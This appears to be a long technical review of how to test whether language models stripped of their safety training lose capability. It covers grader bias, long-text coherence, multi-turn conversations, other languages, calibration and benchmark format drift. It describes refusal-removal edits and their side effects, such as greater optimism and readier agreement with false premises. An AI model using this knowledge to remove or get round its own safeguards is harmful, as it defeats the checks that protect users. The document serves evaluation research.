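Zheng and colleagues wanted such a test because multiple-choice scores barely distinguished chat models from models without chat training. In their example, LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, and Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from it, both correctly answered an MMLU question about what happens to the money supply when the US central bank buys bonds. When then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, Vicuna-13B discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs, while LLaMA-13B wrote "increasing the money supply" three times with small additions. A model stripped of its safety training could deteriorate in the same way without its MMLU score falling.

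The average can hide a loss in one category. If removing safety training took two points off every coding answer and nothing elsewhere, the model's average score would fall by only 0.25. If the difference between the original and stripped models' scores had a standard deviation of two points across 80 questions, the 95% interval on the average change would be about ±0.44, too wide to distinguish the coding loss from noise. A loss that affects only follow-up answers is also halved in the average, so it helps to publish separate scores for the two turns.

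### Mistakes that a grader lets through

GPT-4's preferences matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This is good evidence that its scores reflect what people like, but people may like a wrong answer.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 noticed errors by showing it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. The number fell to six when they had it reason step by step, and to three when they gave it a reference solution. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem by itself but went wrong after reading the mistaken answers. This weakness is a problem for testing models whose safety training has been removed, because the edit could leave a model's writing fluent while making its content less accurate.

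Later graders have the same difficulty. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a test that pairs right answers with wrong ones, GPT-4o scored 56.57% overall, even when prompted to write its own reference answer first. *FairJudge* (2026) cites surveys that still list robustness as an open challenge for model graders.

Graders can also reward padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A model that had begun to repeat itself after its safety training was removed could therefore score higher with a weak grader.

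Instead of marking each answer separately, a grader can compare both models' answers and pick the better one. This should make small differences easier to find, but the order of the answers then affects the verdict, especially when they are alike. When Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. A lightly edited model may well write nearly the same answers as its original. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

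Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order, but Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift if the grader changes. The same version of the same grader therefore needs to score both models. The original model's published score is a poor baseline if the grader that produced it has since been replaced.

### Coherence in long answers

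A grader's overall impression of whether a long text is coherent is hard to compare between models. Counting specific failures is easier. Suppose a user asks for a 3,000-word manual for a coffee machine, with all measurements in metric units. It could fail in four ways that a reader or a program can check:

- **contradiction**: one page says to unplug the machine before cleaning it, and a later page says to leave it on;
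- **repetition**: a passage repeats earlier text and adds nothing, which a program can measure as the share of eight-word sequences that have already appeared;
- **a dropped requirement**: the manual starts in metric units and later switches to ounces;
- **failure to finish**: the text stops partway or runs on without an end, although the output limit leaves plenty of room.

A model is less likely to contradict itself in a short answer because fewer pairs of statements could conflict. A text with 10 factual statements contains 45 pairs, while one with 100 contains 4,950. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the short text has a 0.4% chance of containing a contradiction and the long one a 39% chance. If an edit to the model doubled the chance of conflict per pair, the figure for the short text would rise to 0.9%, a change no ordinary test would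 detect, but the figure for the long text would rise to 63%.

Young's 2026 study provides some evidence on repetition before and after modification. A program checked for answers that were empty, repetitive or mostly unprintable characters, and flagged at most 0.6% of the answers from any of the ten original models or 42 modified versions, so the edits did not cause widespread collapse. But Young stopped every answer at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, and 65.8% of the modified models' answers that were not refusals reached that limit, so the study could not detect failures that would have appeared later. The answers also came from the refusal test's prompts, which are a poor sample of ordinary long writing tasks.

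If 0.6% of answers break down in each 512 tokens, about 4.6% will have broken down by 4,000 tokens. The true figure could be higher, because a model that has started to repeat itself has more repeated text to continue from. It may never stop, as sometimes happened with one edited version of GPT-OSS-20B.

Young's check did not test for contradictions or dropped requirements either, so it does not show whether stripped models stay coherent over several thousand words. To test this directly, a researcher could give the original and stripped models the same long writing tasks, set the output limit at several times the requested length, and record where each type of failure first occurs. The researcher could then compare the share of each model's texts still free of failures at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. Equal lengths matter because longer texts have more room for contradictions.

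### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that MT-Bench and most of its successors treat a conversation as a series of tasks that are related but can be graded separately. In real conversations, people often leave out information that the model needs and supply it later.

To imitate this, they split ordinary benchmark questions into pieces. In one question, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that some melt. If a model answers before the message about melting, it will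 give three hours and then have to abandon its own answer.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It reveals at most one piece per message, picking the piece that best fits the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. It also checks each reply for an attempted answer and extracts any it finds for marking. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or no pieces are left. The model being tested can therefore make several attempts, which makes the task somewhat easier than it sounds.

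Laban and Hayashi ran 600 instructions on 15 released models, with ten runs for each model and version of the task. The models scored an average of 39% lower when an instruction was split into pieces and sent over several turns than when the original came in one message. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns.

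The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on the four tasks marked as right or wrong, in per cent.

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 91.8 | 61.5 |
| Database queries | 91.1 | 87.9 | 35.4 |
| Calls to software tools | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
| Python functions | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |

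The last row shows why the single-message list is necessary. Llama-3.3-70B's coding score fell by about 20 points, but 19 of those were already lost when the model received all the pieces in one message. For this model, the rewording caused nearly all of the loss on the coding task but very little loss on the database task.

In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting each instruction across two turns was enough to make performance much less reliable. MT-Bench also has two turns, so its main limitation here is that the second turn sets a new task instead of supplying a missing part of the first.

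Laban and Hayashi attribute the losses partly to early answers. The models filled gaps with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too soon and kept relying on those solutions after new information had made them wrong. The models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

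When the user restated every piece of information at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it scored when the same pieces came in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap probably comes from the influence of its own earlier replies.

### Comparing an original and a stripped model over several turns

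The studies of stripped models provide little evidence about this kind of conversation. Qi and colleagues did test more than one turn, but only with MT-Bench. Finding out more would be fairly cheap. Laban and Hayashi put the cost of their main experiment at about $5,000 for 15 models. At the same rate, testing two models would cost less than $700.

Both models would receive the same pieces, once in a single message and once over several turns. The quantity of interest is

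extra loss over turns = (stripped in one message − stripped over turns) − (original in one message − original over turns)

In mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B scored 91.8% in a single turn and 61.5% over several turns, a drop of 30.3 points. Suppose a version stripped of its safety training scored 90.0% and 50.0%, a drop of 40.0 points. Only 9.7 of those points would be an extra loss. A tester who looked only at the stripped model would blame the edit for the whole drop, even though nearly all current chat models in the study also did worse over several turns.

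Comparing drops in percentage points can be misleading if the edit also lowered the single-message score. If the original model falls from 90% to 60% and the stripped model from 60% to 40%, the stripped model loses fewer points, but both keep two-thirds of their single-message score. Publishing all four scores lets readers make either comparison.

Repeated runs are essential. If both models succeed on about 90% of a task's 100 instructions in one message and 60% over several turns, one run of each would leave the extra loss with a 95% interval of roughly ±16 points from random variation between runs. Ten runs would narrow it to about ±5. Repetition would still be needed if the models always chose the most likely token. When Laban and Hayashi made both the user model and the model under test do this, the gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation was still about 30 points.

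They define that gap as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on one instruction, and best performance as the 90th percentile. Across the 15 models, best performance fell by 16% over several turns, while the gap more than doubled. But for tasks marked right or wrong, these measures are too coarse to compare two similar models. Any model that succeeds between two and eight times out of ten has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0. Removing a model's safety training could therefore cut its successes from eight to two without changing either figure, so the average score is a better measure.

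The simulated user also adds variation because it chooses the next piece in response to the model's replies, so two models can receive the same facts in different orders. Fixing the order would make the comparison cleaner, but the conversations would sound less natural. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini's mistakes disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them. A tester would need to repeat that check on the stripped model's conversations, in case GPT-4o-mini is worse at finding answers in that model's replies.

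Training a model never to refuse might also make it less likely to say that it lacks information. This could plausibly hurt it in long conversations, where answering too early is one cause of lost performance. Laban and Hayashi's method already sorts replies into categories that include requests for clarification, hedging and attempts at an answer. If the stripped model attempted answers earlier than the original and its performance fell more over several turns, that would support this explanation.

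### Why an English score cannot stand for other languages

To answer a chemistry question in Hindi, a model has to understand the Hindi, recall the chemistry and write the answer in Hindi. An English test checks the chemistry and the model's English, but not its Hindi. An edit could leave the chemistry intact but make the model misread Hindi questions or answer them in English.

The way people make stripped models gives some reason to expect uneven damage across languages. Young's automated search rejected edits that made too large a change to the first token of answers to harmless English prompts, but it could have accepted an edit that damaged the model's Hindi. The damage might still be small if the model uses much the same internal signals in every language, but we can't tell from an English score.

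Arditi et al. and Young used English benchmarks, so their results don't show whether models lose ability in other languages. Young cites a study in which a bias that depended on the script of the text persisted after a direct edit to the model. But that finding concerns the model's attitudes and doesn't show whether it can still do mathematics in another language.

A suitable test would put the same questions to the original and the stripped model in several languages and report the change in each. If accuracy in one of 14 languages fell from 50% to 30% and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 1.4 points. But if each of the 14 comparisons independently has a 5% chance of showing a significant change by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 51%. A surprising fall in one language therefore needs a second set of questions to confirm it.

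Translating the model's answers into English before marking them would be risky. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, had to do this to judge whether models had complied with harmful requests. When they checked 100 translations from each language, 91% to 99% preserved the meaning for six languages, but only 74% did for Irish and Tagalog. That may be accurate enough to tell compliance from refusal, but on a test of knowledge or reasoning, translation errors could cause many correct answers to be marked wrong.

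### An analogy from ordinary further training

In their main experiment, Hawkins and colleagues trained six small chat models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmless requests and answers in English or in one of eight other languages. They then measured refusal, English knowledge and perplexity. They did not set out to remove refusal, so the experiment is an analogy for what may happen when someone removes safety training.

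Perplexity on English text gave no sign of damage, and after one pass through the training data it had fallen, whichever language the data was in. On Wikipedia text in each model's training language, Irish was the only language where perplexity consistently differed from that of the original models, falling in the Gemma and Qwen models and rising in the Llama models.

An English check would have missed both changes, but poor training data may explain them. Native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. The other seven languages showed no consistent change, so English perplexity was a fair guide to perplexity in most of them.

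English perplexity did not always reflect how a model behaved. After training, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with fewer ordinary, harmless requests, but its English perplexity had not shown a problem. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was starting to collapse.

Refusal also changed differently across languages. After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did. But training it in languages other than English generally made it comply less often in English. A model may therefore count as stripped in one language but not in another, so testers should measure refusal in each language before comparing capability across them.

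### The analogy with compression

Research on model compression offers more results on whether English knowledge scores reflect other abilities. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression methods and found that they mostly preserved scores on knowledge tests but did more damage to reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages. Compression is only an analogy, because it changes weights throughout a model and can remove half of them, whereas the edits that remove refusal are usually much more limited.

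For example, one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, made by removing half of the model's layers and retraining the rest, kept 92% of the original's average score on knowledge tests. It kept 66% of the original's score for multilingual and cultural ability, 49% for instruction following and 47% for reasoning.

The multilingual figure needs careful interpretation because half of it comes from BBQ, a test of social bias, and half from Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 languages. The next table leaves out BBQ and gives scores in per cent for three compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B. GPTQ stores the weights less precisely, Minitron-Depth removes half the layers, and Wanda sets half the weights to zero.

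| Method | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite | GSM8K | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 61.4 → 61.4 | 56.0 → 49.3 | 76.8 → 71.6 | 28.3 → 25.3 |
| Minitron-Depth | 61.4 → 60.9 | 56.0 → 42.8 | 76.8 → 30.0 | 28.3 → 14.0 |
| Wanda | 61.4 → 40.6 | 56.0 → 40.7 | 76.8 → 19.5 | 28.3 → 20.7 |

The GPTQ and Minitron-Depth results show that English MMLU can miss large losses in other languages. English scores barely changed, but scores across 14 languages fell by nearly 7 and 13 points respectively. All the questions are multiple-choice, so a switch from short answers to long ones can't explain the difference. The Minitron model also lost more than half its score on GSM8K and half on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

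The Wanda version does not fit the pattern, because it lost a third of its English MMLU score but only about a quarter of its multilingual one. Von Rad and colleagues cite it as a case in which performance in other languages fell more than knowledge did, but their knowledge score averages MMLU with easier tests, on which scores fell less. On MMLU alone, 13 of the 17 compressed versions they tested lost a larger share of their score on the multilingual test than on the English one. The four exceptions were all versions of Llama-3.1-8B with some weights set to zero, and two of those scored close to chance on MMLU.

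The gap was also much smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, where GPTQ reduced the MMLU score by 1.0 point and the multilingual score by 1.3. Scores did not consistently fall more in languages with little online text than in widely used ones, so testing a single rare language would not reliably reveal the worst loss. The analogy supports testing other languages directly, but it doesn't show how much an English score understates the damage in general.

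Von Rad and colleagues offer an explanation that could also apply to stripped models. The methods that set weights to zero use a sample of text, usually general web text, to decide which weights matter. When the researchers used mathematics and science problems instead, GSM8K accuracy in one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.9% to 55%, and knowledge scores held up. The same change did not significantly improve the reasoning of models whose weights were stored less precisely. So for at least some kinds of edit, the text used to limit the damage affects which abilities the model keeps. If that is also true of removing refusal, an edit checked only against short English prompts would be most likely to do damage in long texts, long conversations and other languages.

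## Calibration and shifts in judgement

People use a model's expressions of doubt to decide which answers to check. Changing a model's weights could alter those expressions while leaving every answer the same, and most capability tests would not detect the change. None of Young's five tests, for instance, measures how sure the model was.

### Two scores for confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 will be right. The simplest check, which *When Confidence Fails* (2026) applies to clinical questions, is to subtract accuracy from average confidence. A positive result means the model is overconfident on average, but overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others.

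Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces this cancelling. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin and averages the gaps without their signs:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

The Brier score averages (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

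Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, and one always states 72% confidence while the other always states 95%. An accuracy test can't tell them apart. Their ECEs are 2 and 25 percentage points, and their Brier scores are

0.70 × (1 − 0.72)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.72)² ≈ 0.210

0.70 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.273

A model whose stated confidence is always 50% scores 0.25 however often it is right, so the second model would have scored better with a constant 50%.

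The Brier score also improves when a model states higher confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a third model states 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. Its accuracy is again 70%, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.17. If an edit made it state 70% every time, users could no longer tell which answers needed checking. Accuracy and ECE would stay the same, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.21. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns for the same reason that a better Brier score is not necessarily due to better calibration.

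Chance errors never cancel out in ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 1,000 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, would typically show an ECE of about three points, so a change of a point or two after an edit means little.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

A tester can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer, which a letter-scored MMLU run already produces and then discards. A tester can also ask the model how sure it is, or count hedging words such as "perhaps". The model has learned to write these expressions of confidence as it learned to write other text, so they need not match the probabilities, and an edit to the model could change either one without the other.

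The original model may not be well calibrated by either measure. Oh and Hwang (2024, *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*) compared models before and after instruction-following training. They found that the effect on calibration varied with the task, the metric and the method of extracting confidence, but that under stricter conditions the training consistently made calibration worse. Undoing part of this training could therefore either improve calibration or damage it.

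Models often state confidence near the top of the scale. In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the text they are given is inadequate, models gave maximum confidence for more than 73% of predictions, although accuracy was only 40% to 69%. If an edit made such a model more confident, its stated confidence would barely rise, because most of its answers are already at the maximum.

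Removing refusals can also change a calibration score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses questions with four options and treats a refusal as an answer given with 25% confidence. Most of the refusals were to questions asking for words from copyrighted texts. If a refusal counts as wrong, it adds only 0.25², or about 0.06, to a sum of Brier scores. A stripped model that answered the same questions with 90% confidence and got 70% of them right would add an average of 0.25 per question. It would score worse even though it gave more correct answers and its confidence on all other questions was unchanged. Comparing the two models only on questions that both answered avoids this problem.

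### Forecasts for 60 Warsaw shares

The most detailed evidence on judgement after an edit comes from a July 2026 experiment on share prices. Models predicted whether shares in 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. The experiment compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with a version of each that had its safety training removed. Each of the four models made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600. All four received the same analysts' briefs, debate transcripts and prompt, and ran on the same software.

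The original models did not refuse any of their 10,800 decisions, so differences in the stripped versions' behaviour could not come from answering questions that the originals had declined. The task was also deliberately almost impossible. No model can be expected to predict weekly share prices well, so a steady difference between two models given the same evidence probably reflects their inclinations rather than their skill.

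| Measure | Gemma, after the edit | Qwen, after the edit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | preregistered and confirmed |
| Length of justifications | longer | longer | exploratory |
| Words of uncertainty in self-criticism | fewer | fewer | exploratory |
| Stated confidence | lower | higher | no common direction |

The optimism result is the strongest because the researchers committed to that prediction in advance. Each stripped model was more optimistic than its original in 16 of the 18 weeks, and at most 2.3 points less optimistic in the other two. A rising market doesn't explain the gap, since both versions had the same evidence and the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen in weeks when the market fell. The statistical intervals account for the tendency of shares to move together within a week.

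The two exploratory results are more tentative. A researcher who examines many features of the text after the experiment is likely to find some that differ by chance, although these two differences appeared in both families. The stripped Gemma used fewer words of uncertainty but stated lower confidence, so counting hedges and reading the stated confidence would have led to opposite conclusions. The stripped models acted no more or less decisively than their originals.

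The researchers argue that the split in stated confidence counts against the idea that stripped models just speak more freely, because that should have made both more confident. They attribute the split to differences between the original models, since both stripped versions came from the same source. The data are too limited to show this, because there was only one edited model per family. The source's exact procedure is also not fully public, so the two edits may have differed in strength. Since repeated edits vary, a second edit of Gemma might have raised its confidence.

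They also rule out general damage, because all the models produced valid structured output and still did well on their measures of instruction following. Those checks are fairly easy to pass, and a model that had lost some ability to weigh evidence could still fill in a form correctly. But such damage would have to make both model families more optimistic, so a change of inclination is a more natural explanation.

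The results may also not extend further, because the experiment covered one task, in Polish, with the models in one assigned role, during a period when the market mostly rose. The optimism may be a general agreeableness unrelated to shares. The researchers offer no mechanism. An earlier pilot had suggested that editing Gemma removed doubt, but the later result on stated confidence showed the reverse. The researchers traced the discrepancy to versions whose weights had been compressed differently, and then had to repeat one model's runs because of a faulty chat template.

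### Whether the shift made calibration worse

Whether a change in confidence improves calibration depends on how often the model is right. If a model's predictions about weekly share prices are correct about half the time and it states 70% confidence, it is overconfident by about 20 points, and a fall to 65% would be an improvement. If both original models were overconfident, the edit could have improved Gemma's calibration and worsened Qwen's.

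The experiment measured outcomes only as investment returns. None of the four models beat buying the shares and holding them. The stripped Gemma gained 0.57% a week on average when the market rose and lost 0.61% when it fell, while the original stayed close to zero in both. Greater optimism would produce this pattern without any change in skill. Returns don't measure whether calls made with 80% confidence came true more often than calls made with 60%. The researchers published every call with its stated confidence, so anyone could match the calls to share prices and calculate a Brier score for each model.

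The result would depend heavily on how the market moved during the period. Suppose that shares rose in 60% of cases, and that the edit switched 12.2 calls in every 100 from down to up, regardless of which shares would rise. About 7.3 of those calls would become right and 4.9 wrong, raising accuracy by 2.4 points. Overconfidence would appear to shrink by the same amount, and in a falling market it would appear to grow. The researchers estimate that they have about 18 weeks of independent evidence. If each week counts as one observation, accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points, which is far too large to estimate calibration reliably.

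### A measurement before and after further training

*Overriding Safety protections of Open-source Models* (Kumar, 2024) comes closer to a direct measurement. Kumar trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers and a control version on safe ones, then gave both versions and the original model 1,000 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. In one condition, Kumar put a false statement before each question. For example, Kumar told the models that Angola gained independence from Spain in 1975, then asked which country it had gained independence from.

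Kumar reports accuracy and the average token probability for right and wrong answers separately, but not expected calibration error (ECE). Weighting the two averages by the numbers of right and wrong answers gives overall confidence, and subtracting accuracy from that gives the overconfidence gap.

| Prompt | Model | Accuracy, % | Average token probability, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
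| Question alone | original | 55.1 | 79.8 | 24.7 |
| Question alone | trained on harmful answers | 52.1 | 71.8 | 19.7 |
| Question alone | trained on safe answers | 55.5 | 79.9 | 24.4 |
| After a false statement | original | 49.2 | 79.9 | 30.7 |
| After a false statement | trained on harmful answers | 29.1 | 77.6 | 48.5 |
| After a false statement | trained on safe answers | 44.4 | 80.9 | 36.5 |

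On the plain questions, the harmful version's confidence was eight points lower than the original's and its accuracy three points lower, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. This suggests that the model had become more trustworthy on these questions, although Kumar treats the lower probabilities as a sign that it had become less so. The model did become slightly worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The average probabilities for right and wrong answers were 16 points apart in the original (87% and 71%) and 13 points apart in the harmful version (78% and 65%).

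After a false statement, the harmful version was much more overconfident than the original. Its accuracy was 20 points lower, but the probabilities it assigned were almost as high. The gap between confidence and accuracy also widened in the control, so further training of any kind may explain part of the change, but probably not most of it.

Average token probability measures confidence imperfectly because a wordy answer contains many predictable tokens unrelated to whether it is right. The experiment also covers only one small model, stored at low precision, and one training run. It shows that the same change to a model can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy on one kind of prompt and widen it on another, so a single calibration figure would have been misleading.

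### Refusing and not knowing

A well-calibrated model should sometimes decline to answer because it doesn't know. If this relies on the same internal signal as refusing harmful requests, removing those refusals would also weaken the model's ability to admit it doesn't know, and its accuracy score might not show the damage. Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and says it doesn't know the other 30. If a version without safety training guesses at those 30 and gets three right, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%, but its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 37.

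In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) asked Qwen3-4B who played a made-up character, Susie Trenton, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its working that it could recall no such character. When they subtracted the safety-refusal signal from its internal activity, the model named an actress who doesn't exist. Across their tests, changing the safety signal also changed how often the model declined questions that were ambiguous or beyond its knowledge. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect. The researchers changed the model's activity only while it was running, and their automatic judge recorded whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were right.

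How much of the "I don't know" signal would survive a permanent edit depends on how far the two overlap. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If an edit removes everything along the safety direction, the fraction of the other signal's length that remains is

√(1 − similarity²)

Itai and colleagues found a similarity of 0.19 between the refusal and "don't know" signals at the layers where their intervention worked best, so removing the refusal signal would leave 98% of the "don't know" signal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found peak similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, which would leave only 61% to 72%. The prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused, so both of their signals include the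 act of refusing. In Itai and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B answered some of the unanswerable questions, which would make its "don't know" signal less like a refusal. Behaviour also might not weaken in proportion to the signal, and Son and colleagues tested only the effects of strengthening the signals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a less alarming result from an experiment that did remove the safety direction. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no answer that could be determined, or were beyond a model's abilities. So those models, at least, kept some of their ability to decline requests for reasons other than harm.

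The overlap also seems to work in the other direction. According to *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), edits meant to make models more truthful can leave them easier to jailbreak, because some of the same components carry signals for both truthfulness and refusal.

*When Confidence Fails* includes a test that would suit a comparison between an original model and the same model with its safety training removed. The test removes the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and leaves an "insufficient information" option. GPT-4o chose that option more often than any other model tested, but only 38.2% of the time, so the comparison would need the original model's rate as a baseline.

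### TruthfulQA and readiness to contradict

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited. *TruthfulQA* (2021) contains only 817 questions, so a fall of one or two points in a single model could easily be chance. But if the edits had no systematic effect, there would be a chance of only about 1 in 8,000 that all 13 scores would fall.

The lower TruthfulQA scores could reflect lost knowledge or just less readiness to contradict a question's premise. Gemma 7B lost 2.4 points on TruthfulQA and gained 0.1 on MMLU, which is evidence against a broad loss of knowledge. A narrower loss is still possible, because the two tests cover different facts and the edit might have damaged the model's knowledge of facts close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

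Kumar's experiment separates the two explanations more clearly because it used the same questions with and without a false statement. The version trained on harmful answers got 521 of the 1,000 right when given only the question and 291 right when a false statement came first. It therefore got at least 230 questions wrong after a false statement that it had answered correctly without one. In this case, most of what looked like lost truthfulness was a greater tendency to agree with the prompt.

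There is some evidence that models internally separate whether an attempted answer is right from whether they will decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can detect the two separately in Llama 3.2 3B. An edit could then change how readily the model answers without erasing the signal for which answers are right. In Qwen3, the two appeared much less distinct.

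The same comparison would work for TruthfulQA and a directly edited model. Besides asking why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, a tester could ask whether there is good evidence that they are, and add a neutral version of each of the other questions. If the stripped model matched its original on the neutral versions and fell behind only on the loaded ones, it would have kept the knowledge but would still give worse answers to users who ask loaded questions.

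## Format drift mistaken for capability loss

A benchmark score can also fall when the model has lost no capability. The testing software puts each question in the format the model expects, the model writes until it stops, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Any of these steps can lead to a correct answer not being counted if the model without safety training receives a different prompt from the original model, or if it formats, words or ends its answers differently.

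### The prompt that reaches the model

Before a chat model receives a user's message, a short script called the chat template joins the message to any standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and adds markers that show where each part begins and ends. The developer trains the model on text in this layout. The template usually comes with the weights but is separate from them, so a stripped model from another publisher may have a different one. With the wrong template, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or fail to end its turn. Its score then falls even if its weights are undamaged.

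Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, describes a prompt-formatting fault in the experiment on Warsaw share prices. The stripped Gemma came with an older template than the original, and this template mishandled messages stored in a structured form. It wrapped the system prompt in brackets and quotation marks and replaced the line breaks with visible codes. The model still produced forecasts, so nothing looked broken. Fafuła found the fault only by checking the finished prompts token by token against the server's logged counts.

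Fafuła discarded that run and collected all 5,400 of the stripped Gemma's decisions again, using the same weights and the original model's template. For the 20 largest companies, the stripped model's extra optimism was greater in the new run, at 14.3 percentage points. The fault had hidden part of a real difference, but in another experiment it could just as easily have created a false one.

The stripped Qwen's template also differed from the original model's, but it produced the same prompts, and the token counts matched for all 1,080 combinations of company and week. Comparing the template files would therefore have flagged both models, so it was necessary to compare the finished prompts to see which difference mattered.

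### Finding the answer

Reference solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the final number. The test software Young used in 2025 and 2026 can mark a model's answer in two ways. The strict rule takes the first number after the hash signs. The flexible rule takes the last number in the output.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens, and the question is how many are left. The right answer is 96 − 30 = 66. The table shows how the two rules would mark six possible endings.

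| How the output ends | Correct answer? | Strict mark | Flexible mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hash signs, then 66 | yes | right | right |
| "The shop has 66 pens left." | yes | wrong | right |
| "That leaves 66 pens, or 8 boxes and 2 loose pens." | yes | wrong | wrong |
| Four hash signs, then 66, then "I can set you 3 more like this." | yes | right | wrong |
| "The shop has 126 pens left, not 66." | no | wrong | right |
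| The output stops after "12 × 8 = 96" | none given | wrong | wrong |

A model that switched from the first ending to the second on every problem would score zero under the strict rule, even if its arithmetic were unchanged. But the flexible rule can also misgrade answers, rejecting a correct one because of a friendly remark after it or accepting a wrong one because the right number happens to come last. A large gap between the two scores is therefore a good reason to read the outputs, but it isn't an exact measure of how much of a loss is due to format. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, an unreviewed practitioner comparison, reports a gap of about 20 points between strict and flexible scores for one model with its safety training removed.

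Code is harder to extract than a number because the software has to find both where the program starts and where it ends. If the software treats the start of the output as code and a stripped model first writes "Here is the function", Python stops at that sentence with a syntax error, and a correct function fails every test. The software can also pick the wrong piece of code if the model shows how to call the function before defining it. When Young repaired the MBPP extractor in the 2026 study, saved logs made it possible to correct earlier scores without rerunning the models.

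Changes of wording can also make programs miscount refusals. In the 2025 comparison, Young counted a response as a refusal if it contained any expression on a list that included "sorry" and "illegal". By that count, six stripped models answered harmful requests in 72.2% of 900 responses. A trained classifier put the figure at 95.7%, mainly because it recognised answers that came with a warning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two figures were 50% and 100%. The classifier also makes mistakes, but the gap is large enough to affect whether a model counts as stripped.

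### An 18.8-point fall under strict marking

The same 2025 comparison contains a loss on GSM8K that could be either damage or format drift. Across three original models and three ways of editing them, score changes ranged from −18.81 to +1.51 percentage points. Both extremes came from Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 70.9% before editing. One edited version fell to 52.1%, and another rose to 72.4%.

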